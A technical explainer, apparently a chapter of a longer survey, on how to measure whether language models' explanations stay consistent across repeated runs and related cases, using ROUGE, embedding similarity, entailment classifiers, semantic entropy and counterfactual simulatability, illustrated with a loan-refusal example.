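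Explanations of one case also share a topic, and often a template. A model might begin every explanation with "After a careful review of the applicant's file, the bank has decided to refuse the loan for the following reasons." These 20 words give no information about the reasons, but they raise the ROUGE-1 score of E1 and E4 from 0 to 0.68, and that of E1 and E2 from 0.48 to 0.78. The gap between the scores for a paraphrase and an unrelated reason shrinks from 0.48 to 0.10.

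Length has a similar effect. The longer the shared text around a changed word, the less that word affects the score. But two explanations of very different length can get a low ROUGE score even if the longer one contains every word of the shorter.

A model can word the same justification in many ways, which can lower the score even when its reasons have not changed. In the DeepSeek test described earlier, *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* reports a drop of 0.199 for questions that asked for a justification. Part of that drop may come from different phrasing rather than different reasons, but the cosine cannot show how much.

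A suitable baseline is the mean similarity b between explanations of different cases with the same verdict. The cases should share a verdict because approvals and refusals use different stock phrases, which would make the baseline too low. The prompt and the required length should also stay the same. The corrected score is

(C − b)/(1 − b).

If explanations of other refusals had a mean cosine of 0.60 with E1 to E4, correcting for this baseline would lower the score from 0.69 to 0.22. A baseline of 0.30 would lower it to 0.55. Like Krippendorff's alpha, the corrected score is too low when the cases really have similar reasons.

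The baseline also shows when a model reuses stock explanations. A model that wrote the same text for every case would have a baseline of 1, which would leave the corrected score undefined. *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?* (2026) measures how often models repeat an explanation word for word across different events when explaining causal relations in financial markets. The reuse rate is one minus the ratio of distinct texts to total texts, so ten explanations with four distinct texts would give 0.6. Of the models tested, Llama models reused text the most.

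### Distance from a reference

LExT takes a different approach and compares each explanation with one written by an expert. For "iterative stability", the model explains the same case five times, and the score is

1 − Var[cos(reference, Eᵢ)], for i = 1 to 5.

A second measure, "paraphrase robustness", applies the same formula to the explanations of three reworded prompts.

Two explanations can be equally similar to the reference without giving any of the same reasons. Suppose the expert wrote "Debt is too high and two payments were missed." One explanation cites only the debt, and another cites only the missed payments. If both have a cosine similarity of 0.70 with the reference, the variance is 0 and the stability is 1, even though they share no reason.

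A two-dimensional example shows the same thing. Suppose the reference has the vector (1, 0) and two explanations have the vectors (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). Each explanation has a cosine of 0.5 with the reference, but their cosine with each other is −0.5.

The formula also compresses the scale, because it squares differences that are already smaller than 1. Shailya and colleagues describe a model whose explanation was coherent in the first run, with a cosine of 0.87, and gibberish by the fifth, with 0.32. If the first four runs had all scored 0.87, the variance would be 0.05 and the stability 0.95. For five cosines between 0 and 1, the score cannot fall below 0.76. (This takes the variance as the mean squared deviation.)

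The published results are all close to the top of this range. Six models tested on two medical datasets had combined consistency scores of 0.964 to 0.999. One of them, Meditron, scored 0.986 and 0.991 for consistency, even though it often wrote dialogue instead of answering the question and scored only 0.33 and 0.28 for correctness. Shailya and colleagues acknowledge that such uniform scores could mean the models are equally good or equally flawed. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance would spread the scores out, and comparing the explanations with each other would solve the problem of equal distance.

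### Sorting explanations into groups

A researcher can also set a threshold and treat every pair that reaches it as a match, instead of averaging similarities. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) offers three levels of strictness, which require a cosine of at least 70%, 80% or 90%. With the cosines assumed above, E1 and E3 match at every level, but E1 and E2 don't match at the strictest.

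*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) uses a threshold to sort repeated explanations into groups. Shergadwala, a researcher at the software company Workday, simulated two human-resources applications. One turns feedback on an employee into a performance review, and the other writes a "career vision statement" from an employee's history and goals. Four models wrote 320 texts for 80 synthetic employee profiles.

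The same four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1) then judged all the texts. They answered yes/no questions about each text, such as whether it had at most 200 words or whether its tone was constructive, and justified every answer. Each judge assessed each text 90 times, in batches of 5, 10, 20, 25 and 30 runs, all at temperature zero.

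To score the justifications, Shergadwala first extracts the key evidence with one of three rules. The number rule takes the main figure, so "The text contains 155 words" becomes "155". The quote rule takes the text in quotation marks. The assertion rule keeps the whole statement except punctuation and common words. A small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, then turns the extracts into vectors, and the clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups those close together. The score, "reasoning stability", is the share of runs in the largest group. If ten runs give 155 words four times, 156 three times, 160 twice and 149 once, the score is 40%.

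The judges almost always repeated their verdicts. Average agreement was between 99.3% and 99.99%, depending on the application and the type of question. Reasoning stability varied far more:

| Extraction rule | Reasoning stability | Lowest-scoring question | Highest-scoring question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 19–30% | word limit in the review | word limit in the vision statement |
| Quote | 74–99% | future tense in the last sentence | a specific phrase on areas for growth |
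| Assertion | 35–95% | action-oriented vision | valid format with the right fields |

Stability was high for questions about discrete items, at 96% when a judge checked for at least two project examples and 92% for at least two listed skills. It was lowest for word counts, at 19%, because the judges gave different figures from run to run while reaching the same verdict. Only one count can be right for a given text, so if the rule extracted the counts correctly, on average no more than about a fifth of them were correct.

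But the low figure doesn't show that the judges changed their reason. "The text has 155 words" and "The text has 160 words" both support a "yes" because the text is under the limit. A rule that extracted "under the limit" would have put these runs in one group and given a score near 100%.

The choice of rule also complicates comparisons between questions. For the question about required fields, Shergadwala suggests that judges sometimes listed the fields and sometimes wrote that all of them were present, which would lower the question's stability to 72% because the extracts differ even though the justifications agree. Applying all three rules to the same justifications would show how much of the variation comes from the rules.

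The threshold matters just as much. Shergadwala set DBSCAN to link extracts only when their cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) was at most 0.05. A looser setting would have merged "155" with "156", because their embeddings are very close. This is consistent with the findings of Deng and colleagues, who included the same embedding model in their test and found that it chose the right number 50.6% of the time, barely better than chance. For bare numbers, comparing the digits would be simpler and need no threshold.

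A threshold strict enough for numbers may be too strict for sentences. If one judge calls a review "constructive throughout" and another calls it "consistently helpful in tone", their comments could easily be more than 0.05 apart. Some of the low scores on questions of tone and style may therefore reflect differences in wording.

The loan explanations show how far the threshold can move the score. Suppose we embed them whole and let a single explanation count as a group:

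| Maximum distance | Groups | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | E1; E2; E3; E4 | 25% |
| 0.05 | E1 and E3; E2; E4 | 50% |
| 0.15 | E1, E2 and E3; E4 | 75% |
| 0.50 | all four | 100% |

At 0.05, the largest group consists of the two explanations that contradict each other. At 0.15, E2 and E3 are in the same group even though they are 0.18 apart, because DBSCAN links each to E1. With word counts, a chain like this could join 155 to 190 one step at a time.

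The number of runs also affects the score. For the 200-word limit, stability was 33% in batches of five runs and 19% over all 90. Five runs that give five different counts still score 20%, because the largest group contains one run out of five. A study with fewer runs will therefore tend to report higher stability, even if the models behave identically.

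## How does entailment separate a paraphrase from a contradiction?

Embeddings reflect how similar two texts are, while natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether the truth of one text determines whether a second text is true or false. A classifier labels each ordered pair "entailment" if the second text follows from the first, "contradiction" if the two cannot both be true, and "neutral" otherwise. Most classifiers also give a probability for each label.

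Many studies use DeBERTa, a language model far smaller than a chatbot, after further training on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs that people have labelled.

### Why both directions matter

E1 entails "Debt is high for this income", but that sentence does not entail E1 because it does not specify the number of accounts. A longer explanation can therefore entail a shorter one without being entailed by it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) treats two texts as equivalent only if each entails the other.

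If we label the loan explanations by hand, every pair happens to get the same label in both directions:

| Pair | Label | Two-way entailment | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 and E2 | entailment | 1 | 1 |
| E1 and E3 | contradiction | 0 | 0 |
| E2 and E3 | contradiction | 0 | 0 |
| E4 and any other | neutral | 0 | 1 |
| Mean over six pairs | | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The two scores differ in whether a different but compatible reason counts as inconsistency. Two-way entailment penalises E4 as heavily as E3, while the non-contradiction score counts E4 as consistent with every other explanation. Two-way entailment is better for applicants who want to know what to change, because they need the same reasons every time. An auditor looking for false statements about the file may care only about contradictions. But a model that gave a new, unrelated reason in every run would get a perfect non-contradiction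 score.

Researchers who compare explanations with verdicts must also decide how to count unclear cases. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o labels each code-review rationale as consistent with its verdict, contradictory or unclear, and the study counts "unclear" as inconsistent. A compromise is to give neutral pairs half a point. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes kernel language entropy, a measure that starts from values of 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The average of these values over the six loan pairs is 0.42.

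If the classifier gives probabilities instead of labels, the researcher also has to combine the two directions into one score. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.95 that E1 entails "Debt is high for this income" and 0.05 that the reverse holds. *Unanimously Wrong* takes the lower figure, so this pair would score 0.05. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) take the higher figure, which would give 0.95. They compare models' explanations of Chinese, Japanese and Korean idioms with reference meanings, and want to know only whether the two are compatible. For repeat samples, taking the higher figure would give vague explanations high scores. "The applicant's finances are weak" arguably follows from each of the four loan explanations, so it could score close to 1 against all of them.

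Neither figure separates a contradiction from a neutral pair, because the probability of entailment is low for both. To treat E3 and E4 differently, a score must also use the probability of contradiction.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced two-way entailment as part of a method for estimating how uncertain a model is about its answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that token probabilities alone are a poor guide because they mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing. In an example from *Semantic Uncertainty*, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 (using natural logarithms) if we treat these as three answers, but falls to 0.33 if we merge the two that mean the same.

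The program groups the texts one at a time. It compares each new text with one member of every existing group, and adds the new text to a group if it and that group's member entail each other. Otherwise the text starts a new group. E1 starts a group, E2 joins it, and E3 and E4 each start their own, which gives {E1, E2}, {E3} and {E4}.

The original method adds up the model's probabilities within each group. A later version by Farquhar and colleagues, which McCabe and colleagues also use, needs only the share of samples in each group, p₁ to pₖ:

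H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The shares here are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits. It would be 0 if all four explanations were equivalent and 2 bits if no two were. (With natural logarithms, 1.5 bits becomes 1.04, so papers should state which base they use.)

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. If the reason in E3 were a recent change of job instead of too many accounts, E3 would no longer contradict E1, but the entropy would still be 1.5 bits.

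One wrong label can also change the result. If the classifier failed to label E1 and E2 as equivalent, each explanation would be alone in its group and the entropy would rise to 2 bits. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) uses spectral clustering to limit this problem. This method forms groups with many links inside them and few between them. It uses all the comparisons at once, so a single mistake matters less, although this helps more with 20 explanations than with four.

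Small samples cause a different error, because some meanings never appear in them. McCabe and colleagues show that the usual formula then underestimates the entropy on average. To estimate how many groups exist in total, they start from a formula that ecologists use for unseen species:

kn / (n − f),

where k is the number of groups found, n the number of samples and f the number of groups with only one member. For E1 to E4, this gives 3 × 4/(4 − 2) = 6, which suggests that more runs would produce about three further kinds of explanation. The formula fails when every sample is in its own group, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with an estimate based on entailment probabilities.

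The adjusted entropy was tested on five models and four sets of questions, using ten samples per question and treating the entropy of 100 samples as the true value. It was closer to that value than the usual formula's estimate in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Gemma 3 on biomedical questions, its mean squared error was 0.69, compared with 1.79 for the usual formula. The test used single-sentence answers. Full explanations can differ in more ways, so ten samples probably miss even more of their variety.

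### Long explanations

Long explanations rarely entail each other. Suppose two explanations give five reasons each, and each reason has a 90% chance of appearing in both, independently of the others. The explanations then entail each other only 59% of the time, or 35% with ten reasons each. As explanations get longer, grouping them by two-way entailment eventually puts each one in its own group, even when they share most of their reasons.

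*Unanimously Wrong* encountered this problem with medical questions. Qwen3-8B answered questions from the MedQA benchmark eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of these unanimous answers were wrong. The hypothesis was that rationales based on real knowledge would cite the same mechanism, while rationales for a shared error would diverge. On the most suspicious questions, however, each rationale ended up in its own group, so the entropy was already at its maximum.

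The full rationales also ran to hundreds of tokens, more than the classifier could process well, and discussed the same answer options in similar vocabulary whether or not they agreed. The study therefore compared only their concluding claims. From the last five sentences of each rationale, a fixed rule keeps up to three that contain a word such as "therefore" or "correct", or only the final sentence if none do. The study did not use a language model to pick out the claims because a model that summarises its own reasoning may obscure the inconsistencies.

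The final score is the average of the lower of the two entailment probabilities for each of the 28 pairs of claims. It separated right from wrong unanimous answers only slightly better than chance. A randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 58.7% of the time on MedQA and 61.3% of the time on a second benchmark, compared with 50% by chance. Grouping gave 57.8% and 59.3%.

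The extraction rule may be part of the reason. In the study's worked example, the rule extracts the claim that option C most accurately describes what an antibody does, which states the answer without giving a reason for it. When all eight answers agree, all eight rationales probably contain such a sentence. In the loan case, the rule could reduce every explanation to "Therefore, the bank should refuse the loan."

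### Comparing claim by claim

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that keeps all the claims. The method was designed for mathematical solutions and is one part of a larger score. The model solves a problem 16 times, and the method discards any solution that doesn't reach the most common answer, so that disagreement about the answer does not count as disagreement about the reasoning. It then splits each remaining solution into claims that each state one thing.

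The distance between two claims c and c′ is one minus the mean of the two entailment probabilities:

d(c, c′) = 1 − ½[p(c ⇒ c′) + p(c′ ⇒ c)].

The program matches the claims of two solutions, without changing their order, so that the total distance is as small as possible. Each matched pair adds the distance between its claims to the total, and each unmatched claim adds 1. The distance between the solutions is this total divided by the number of claims in the longer solution. The stability score is one minus the mean distance over all pairs of solutions.

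The method also works on the loan explanations, since all four are for refusals. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the entailment probability is 1 between claims with the same meaning and 0 between all others.

| Pair | Cheapest alignment | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| E1 and E2 | both claims match | 0/2 = 0 |
| E1 and E3 | the debt claims match, the account claims do not | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| E2 and E3 | the debt claims match, the account claims do not | 1/2 = 0.5 |
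| E4 and any other | one mismatch, one claim left over | 2/2 = 1 |
| Mean over six pairs | | 0.67 |

The stability is therefore 0.33, twice the score for two-way entailment between whole texts, because E3 now gets credit for the reason it shares with E1 and E2. An explanation that cites only the debt would also get partial credit, at a distance of 0.5 from E1. But this score, like the Jaccard index, cannot distinguish a contradiction from a different reason.

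The fixed order suits mathematics, where later steps build on earlier ones, but not a list of independent reasons. Suppose one run gives E1 and another gives "There are too few credit accounts, and debt is high for this income." The program can match the debt claims or the account claims, but not both, so one claim in each explanation is left over. The cost is 2 and the distance is 1, the same as for two explanations with nothing in common. Matching the claims one to one in any order would give a distance of 0.

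Shukla and colleagues have not yet reported any test results. Their results table contains only placeholders, and a planned pilot on 100 problems has produced no figures. In the main study, people will check 2,400 solutions to problems from two mathematics benchmarks. The study is meant to show, among other things, whether unstable reasoning reveals faulty solutions that agreement on the answer would hide. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that two different proofs can support the same answer, so low stability does not always indicate a fault. Until results appear, the method's main advantage over whole-text entailment is the partial credit shown in the hand calculation.

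### Classifiers and language models as judges

Instead of training a classifier, a researcher can ask a general language model whether one text entails the other. McCabe and colleagues compared both approaches with a person's judgement. GPT-4o-mini answered 131 questions 100 times each, and the person sorted the answers by meaning. Each question had several correct answers. One, for example, asked for the name of a piece by Beethoven. The table shows the share of answer pairs on which each method agreed with the person about whether the two answers meant the same thing.

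| Method | Answers with several meanings | Answers all with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (DeBERTa) | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Language model as judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, best threshold | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The classifier did at least as well as the judge by this measure, and it needs less compute. When the answers had several meanings, the judge did better on a measure that compares whole groupings, scoring 0.72 to the classifier's 0.64. Embeddings came close to both, perhaps because short answers like these seldom negate one another. The test therefore shows little about how the methods would handle E1 and E3.

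Kuhn and colleagues had found higher accuracy for an earlier DeBERTa classifier. It agreed with their own labels for 300 generated answers 92.7% of the time on one set of trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given passage.

If a method mislabels 15% of equivalent pairs and 15% of the others, low consistency scores tend to rise and high ones to fall. The expected two-way score for E1 to E4 rises from 0.17 to 0.27, while four explanations that were all equivalent would score 0.85 on average instead of 1. In practice, one kind of error may be more common than the other. McCabe and colleagues warn that a classifier may fail to match texts that differ only slightly in wording, which would make explanations look less consistent than they are.

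Language models have done well as judges in a related task. In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) trained models to detect hate speech in social media posts and explain each label. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each explanation supported its label. One of the researchers independently labelled 150 random cases, and the chance-corrected agreement between the two was 0.92. But GPT-4o-mini found that about 98% of all explanations supported their labels, so a random sample of 150 would contain only three or four that didn't, too few to show how reliably it detects contradictions.

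The labels offered in the prompt also affect the result. McCabe and colleagues let the judge choose between entailment, contradiction and neutral. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025), which compares a model's stated explanation with its own reasoning text, allows only "consistent" and "inconsistent". With only those two, the judge would have to decide how to treat a pair like E1 and E4. The paper's prompt also includes a warning that the model may have guessed the answer and invented the reasoning afterwards, which could make the judge more likely to choose "inconsistent".

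A judge may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the explanations. For this reason, Shukla and colleagues plan to use judges from a different model family, and they do not count a smaller or retrained version of the same model as independent.

None of these accuracy figures comes from comparing two full explanations. Before using a classifier or a judge for this, researchers should have people label a sample of pairs from the same task. The sample needs enough contradictions to measure how many the method misses, so researchers may have to write some by hand, as with E3.

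### Specialist terms and unstated premises

A classifier trained on everyday sentences may not recognise that "the DTI exceeds the cap" means the same as "debt is too high for this income". It would probably label the pair neutral, and the score would fall even though the reason had not changed. Shukla and colleagues avoid some of these errors by putting numbers, units and variable names into a standard form and using algebra software to check whether two formulas are equal. They note that medicine and law would need their own checking methods. For loan explanations, a simple start would be to replace abbreviations with full terms before comparing.

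The language of the explanations can also affect the score. Kang and colleagues' compatibility score averaged 0.69 for idioms in simplified Chinese and 0.30 for Korean ones. The explanations of the Korean idioms may have been worse, since the models were much worse at unscrambling those idioms. But the classifier may handle Korean less well, which could account for part of the gap.

Some entailments hold only if the classifier has information that neither text states. Kuhn and colleagues point out that "Paris" doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris" on its own, but does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?", so they attach the question to both answers. In the loan case, "Two payments were missed last year" entails "The payment record breaks the bank's rules" only if the rules allow fewer than two missed payments.

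Adding the bank's rules to both texts would solve this, but adding the applicant's whole file as well could make two different reasons count as equivalent. The rules and the file together already entail every accurate statement about the applicant, so if E1 and E4 are both accurate, each would entail the other.

Rewording each explanation as a claim about the decision avoids this, for example "The bank refused because two payments were missed." The file shows that the payments were missed, but not that they were the reason. The wording of the prompt also determines whether E4 conflicts with the others. If the model is asked for one reason, E1 and E4 remain compatible, because the bank may have had several. If it is asked for all the reasons, E4 implies that the debt played no part, so it contradicts E1, E2 and E3. Five of the six pairs are then contradictory, and the non-contradiction score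 falls from 0.67 to 0.17, the same as the score for two-way entailment.

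## Does an explanation hold on related cases?

An explanation of one verdict also implies what the verdict should be in some related cases. If a model refuses an applicant and gives the explanation "debt is high for this income, and there are too few credit accounts" (E1), a reader will expect it to refuse a second applicant who has the same income and accounts but more debt. A researcher can submit the second applicant's file and check whether the model refuses it.

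The usual name for this property is counterfactual simulatability. The reader "simulates" the model by predicting its verdict on a counterfactual, an altered version of the original case. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this from forward simulation, where the reader predicts the verdict on the original case from the case and its explanation. Forward simulation can be too easy because the explanation may reveal the verdict, as E1 reveals that the bank refused.

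### The procedure

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, set out a procedure that later studies build on:

1. The model gives a verdict and an explanation for one input.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes related inputs that it should settle.
3. A person or another language model infers from the explanation what the verdict on each related input will be, and drops any input that the explanation leaves open.
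4. The researcher submits the remaining inputs to the original model and counts how often its verdict matches the expected one.

People disagree most about the third step. In one example, a model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this explanation was enough to infer the model's answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, since the model would again compare lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation doesn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks.

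To reduce such disagreement, Chen and colleagues told annotators to treat the task as one of entailment. Annotators had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant, but could fill gaps with common knowledge. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores, but "omnivores can eat meat" doesn't imply anything about pigs and chopsticks. Under this rule, a model is sometimes marked inconsistent even though it followed its own explanation. If it wrongly believes that pigs are not omnivores, it can answer "no" about pigs without contradicting what it said about omnivores.

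### Precision and generality

Simulation precision is the share of settled cases on which the model gives the expected verdict:

precision = (1/|C*|) × Σ 1[expected verdict = actual verdict], summed over C*,

where C* is the set of related cases that the explanation settles, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

Suppose a researcher tests E1 on ten altered versions of the applicant's file, each identical to the original except for the change shown.

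| Change to the file | Verdict E1 implies | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Higher debt | refuse | refuse |
| Lower income | refuse | refuse |
| One credit account fewer | refuse | refuse |
| Different job, same income | refuse | refuse |
| Different postcode | refuse | approve |
| Longer employment history | refuse | approve |
| Debt repaid | unsettled | not counted |
| More credit accounts | unsettled | not counted |
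| Debt repaid, more accounts | unsettled | not counted |
| Debt repaid, more accounts, three missed payments | unsettled | not counted |

E1 implies an answer in six cases, and the model's answer matches it in four of them, so the precision is 4/6 = 0.67. E1 implies no answer in the next two cases because it doesn't specify whether either problem alone would lead to a refusal. The ninth case has neither problem, but E1 still implies no answer because the bank might have had other reasons to refuse. A less strict reader would expect an approval there, which would add a seventh case and make the precision 5/7 or 4/7, depending on the model's answer.

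A vague explanation can avoid mismatches. "The application falls below our standards" does not specify the standards, so it doesn't imply an answer for any of the ten cases. Its precision is 0/0, which is undefined. If a study leaves such explanations out of its average, they don't lower the model's score.

An explanation can also be precise but very narrow, so Chen and colleagues report a second score, simulation generality. It is one minus the mean similarity between pairs of settled cases, which can be measured with a word-level Jaccard index, a cosine between embeddings or another measure of overlap. Suppose "all birds can fly" settles "Can penguins fly?", "Can eagles fly?" and "Can robins fly?". Without the word "can", each pair shares one word out of three, so the generality is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. If we replace the third question with "Could a robin cross a river?", which shares no content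 words with the other two, the mean similarity falls to 1/9 and the generality rises to 0.89.

Generality is also undefined for the vague refusal, because it needs at least two settled cases. Even when it is defined, it doesn't measure how many cases an explanation settles. The share of generated cases that an explanation settles shows the problem more directly. It is 6 of 10 for E1 and 0 of 10 for the vague refusal.

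### Early results

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning, and on a task in which the model picks the better of two replies. Human annotators could infer the model's answer from its explanation for about 59% of the related questions generated for StrategyQA. Precision, the share of these inferred answers that matched the model's actual answers, was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It was higher on the reply task, at 85% to 93%, but there GPT-4 inferred the answers instead of human annotators. Asking for the explanation before the answer made no clear difference.

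The test could detect bad explanations. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%. However, explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise. Plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.01 with precision, although different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.39.

Generality did not correlate with precision either, so a broad explanation was about as likely to mislead as a narrow one.

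In their 2024 paper with the penguin example, Chen and colleagues measured explanation consistency by simulation precision. LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, averaged 66.7% on four datasets and 76.1% on seven others before they fine-tuned it on synthetic examples of consistent explanations. The score did not correlate with explanation length on any of the seven, so a model could not raise it just by writing more or less.

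They also checked whether inconsistent explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. Across those seven datasets, the average correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.099. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 1% of the variation, so the consistency score gives almost no indication of whether a particular answer is right.

### When the output is a text

Verdicts such as "yes" and "refuse" are easy to compare, but no reader could predict a summary's exact wording from an explanation. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore split an explanation into units of content, such as "the key event" and "quotes". They count the explanation as applying to a new article only if the article contains all of these units. Precision is the share of the units that also appear in the model's summary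 of that article. If an explanation lists four units and the summary includes three, precision is 0.75.

They applied this to news summaries and to answers to patients' questions. For the medical questions, they used the patient details in an explanation to decide whether it settled a new question, and checked whether the answer included the actions the explanation suggested. The table shows the precision when GPT-4 Turbo was the annotator.

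| Model | Summaries, explanation first | Summaries, explanation after | Medical advice, explanation first | Medical advice, explanation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The low medical scores may have a harmless cause. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of someone who has chest pain during exercise. A model might advise them to train less hard, but if they add that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it. The new advice is sensible, and the explanation of the first answer may still have been accurate.

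The method also worked less well on medical text. In the part of the study that people annotated, GPT-4 Turbo split 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of the explanations for summaries. Of the 90 medical questions it generated, 52 contained every patient detail they needed.

The high scores for summaries are less impressive than they look because the models were instructed to describe their approach in abstract terms, without revealing the article's topic. An explanation that the summary will include the key event fits almost any competent summary of any news story, and a reader could have predicted that much without it.

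### What the reader could have guessed anyway

The loan example has the same weakness. A reader who knows only that the bank refused the first applicant might guess "refuse" for every similar file, and would also be right on four of the six settled cases. E1 therefore has a precision of 0.67 without making the predictions more accurate.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this by having a predictor model guess twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Their score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

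NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If E1 raises the share of correct predictions from 7 in 10 to 8 in 10, the NSG is 0.1/0.3 = 0.33. The NSG is 0 if the explanation makes no difference and negative if it misleads the predictor more often than it helps.

The study covered 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They answered questions built from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave. Five models, some of which were also among the 18, made the predictions. Explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives an NSG of 11% to 37%.

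Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped the predictors more, even when the other model was stronger. This is evidence that they contain some information about the model itself, not only sensible remarks about heart disease that any model could make. Still, for 5% to 15% of explanations, all five predictors made wrong predictions.

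People seem to benefit less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions based on StrategyQA. The participants' accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them. With 700 predictions in each condition, that is a difference of about 14 correct predictions, which could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Explanations could do harm if they make people much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate.

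In the same study, explanations helped language models far more, raising a weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15. Some of this gain may come from how the study scored missing guesses. Without an explanation, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of yes/no follow-up question, below the 50% expected from random guessing. It probably gave no guess in many cases, and those would have counted as errors, whereas human participants had to guess every time.

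In the 2026 study, the judges were poor substitutes for people, since a judge's predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. But the tasks were different, since the 2023 annotators decided what an explanation entailed, while the 2026 participants guessed what a model would do.

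### Who chooses the related cases

The choice of cases can affect a study's result more than the explanations do. Hong and Roth compared follow-up questions that language models wrote freely with four kinds of controlled edit. The first changes a quantifier, so "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" The second replaces a key word, such as changing "car" to "sports car" in a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car. The third adds background facts, and the fourth changes an assumption behind the question.

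Without explanations, participants predicted GPT-4's answer correctly 82% of the time after a quantifier change but only 36% after a changed assumption. The effect of explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6. The accuracy reported by a study that used only one kind of question could therefore depend heavily on which kind it used.

Related cases can also be too far from the original. Mayne and colleagues criticise an example from the 2023 study in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

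An alternative is to take related cases from the dataset itself. Two records count as related if they differ in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. This avoids the impossible patients that random edits can create, and it also tests combinations of changes. However, it requires a table of records with fixed fields, which someone studying open-ended conversations usually doesn't have.

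Another option is to keep only related questions on which the model and the simulator disagree about the right answer, as Hase and Potts (2026) did in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. The simulator then cannot predict the model's answer just by giving its own, and has to use what it knows about the model. Access to the chain of thought of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, initially raised the simulator's accuracy by only 1.5 points on each of two datasets. All the gains that Mayne and colleagues report are larger, though the models, cases and tasks differ.

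The harshest way to choose related cases is to search for ones that make the model contradict itself. Camburu and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2019. According to Hase and Potts's summary, they found that an inconsequential change to the input could lead a model to generate two directly contradictory explanations. In the loan case, a search program might reorder the fields of the file or reword the request until the model switches from "too few credit accounts" to "too many", though the number of accounts hasn't changed.

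The success rate of such a search is the share of starting cases for which it finds at least one contradiction, so it depends on how many altered files the program tries. If each altered file independently has a 1% chance of producing a contradiction, the same model will have a success rate of about 10% with ten attempts per applicant and 63% with a hundred. A high success rate shows that contradictions are easy to provoke, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary applicant would receive one. Comparing two models by success rate is fair only if the search method and the number of attempts are the same for both.

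### Which of the two is at fault

A mismatch between an explanation and a later verdict does not show which of them is wrong. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. It then answered "no" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there. The explanation may not have described what produced the first answer, or it may have been accurate and the model failed to apply the same knowledge to the second question.

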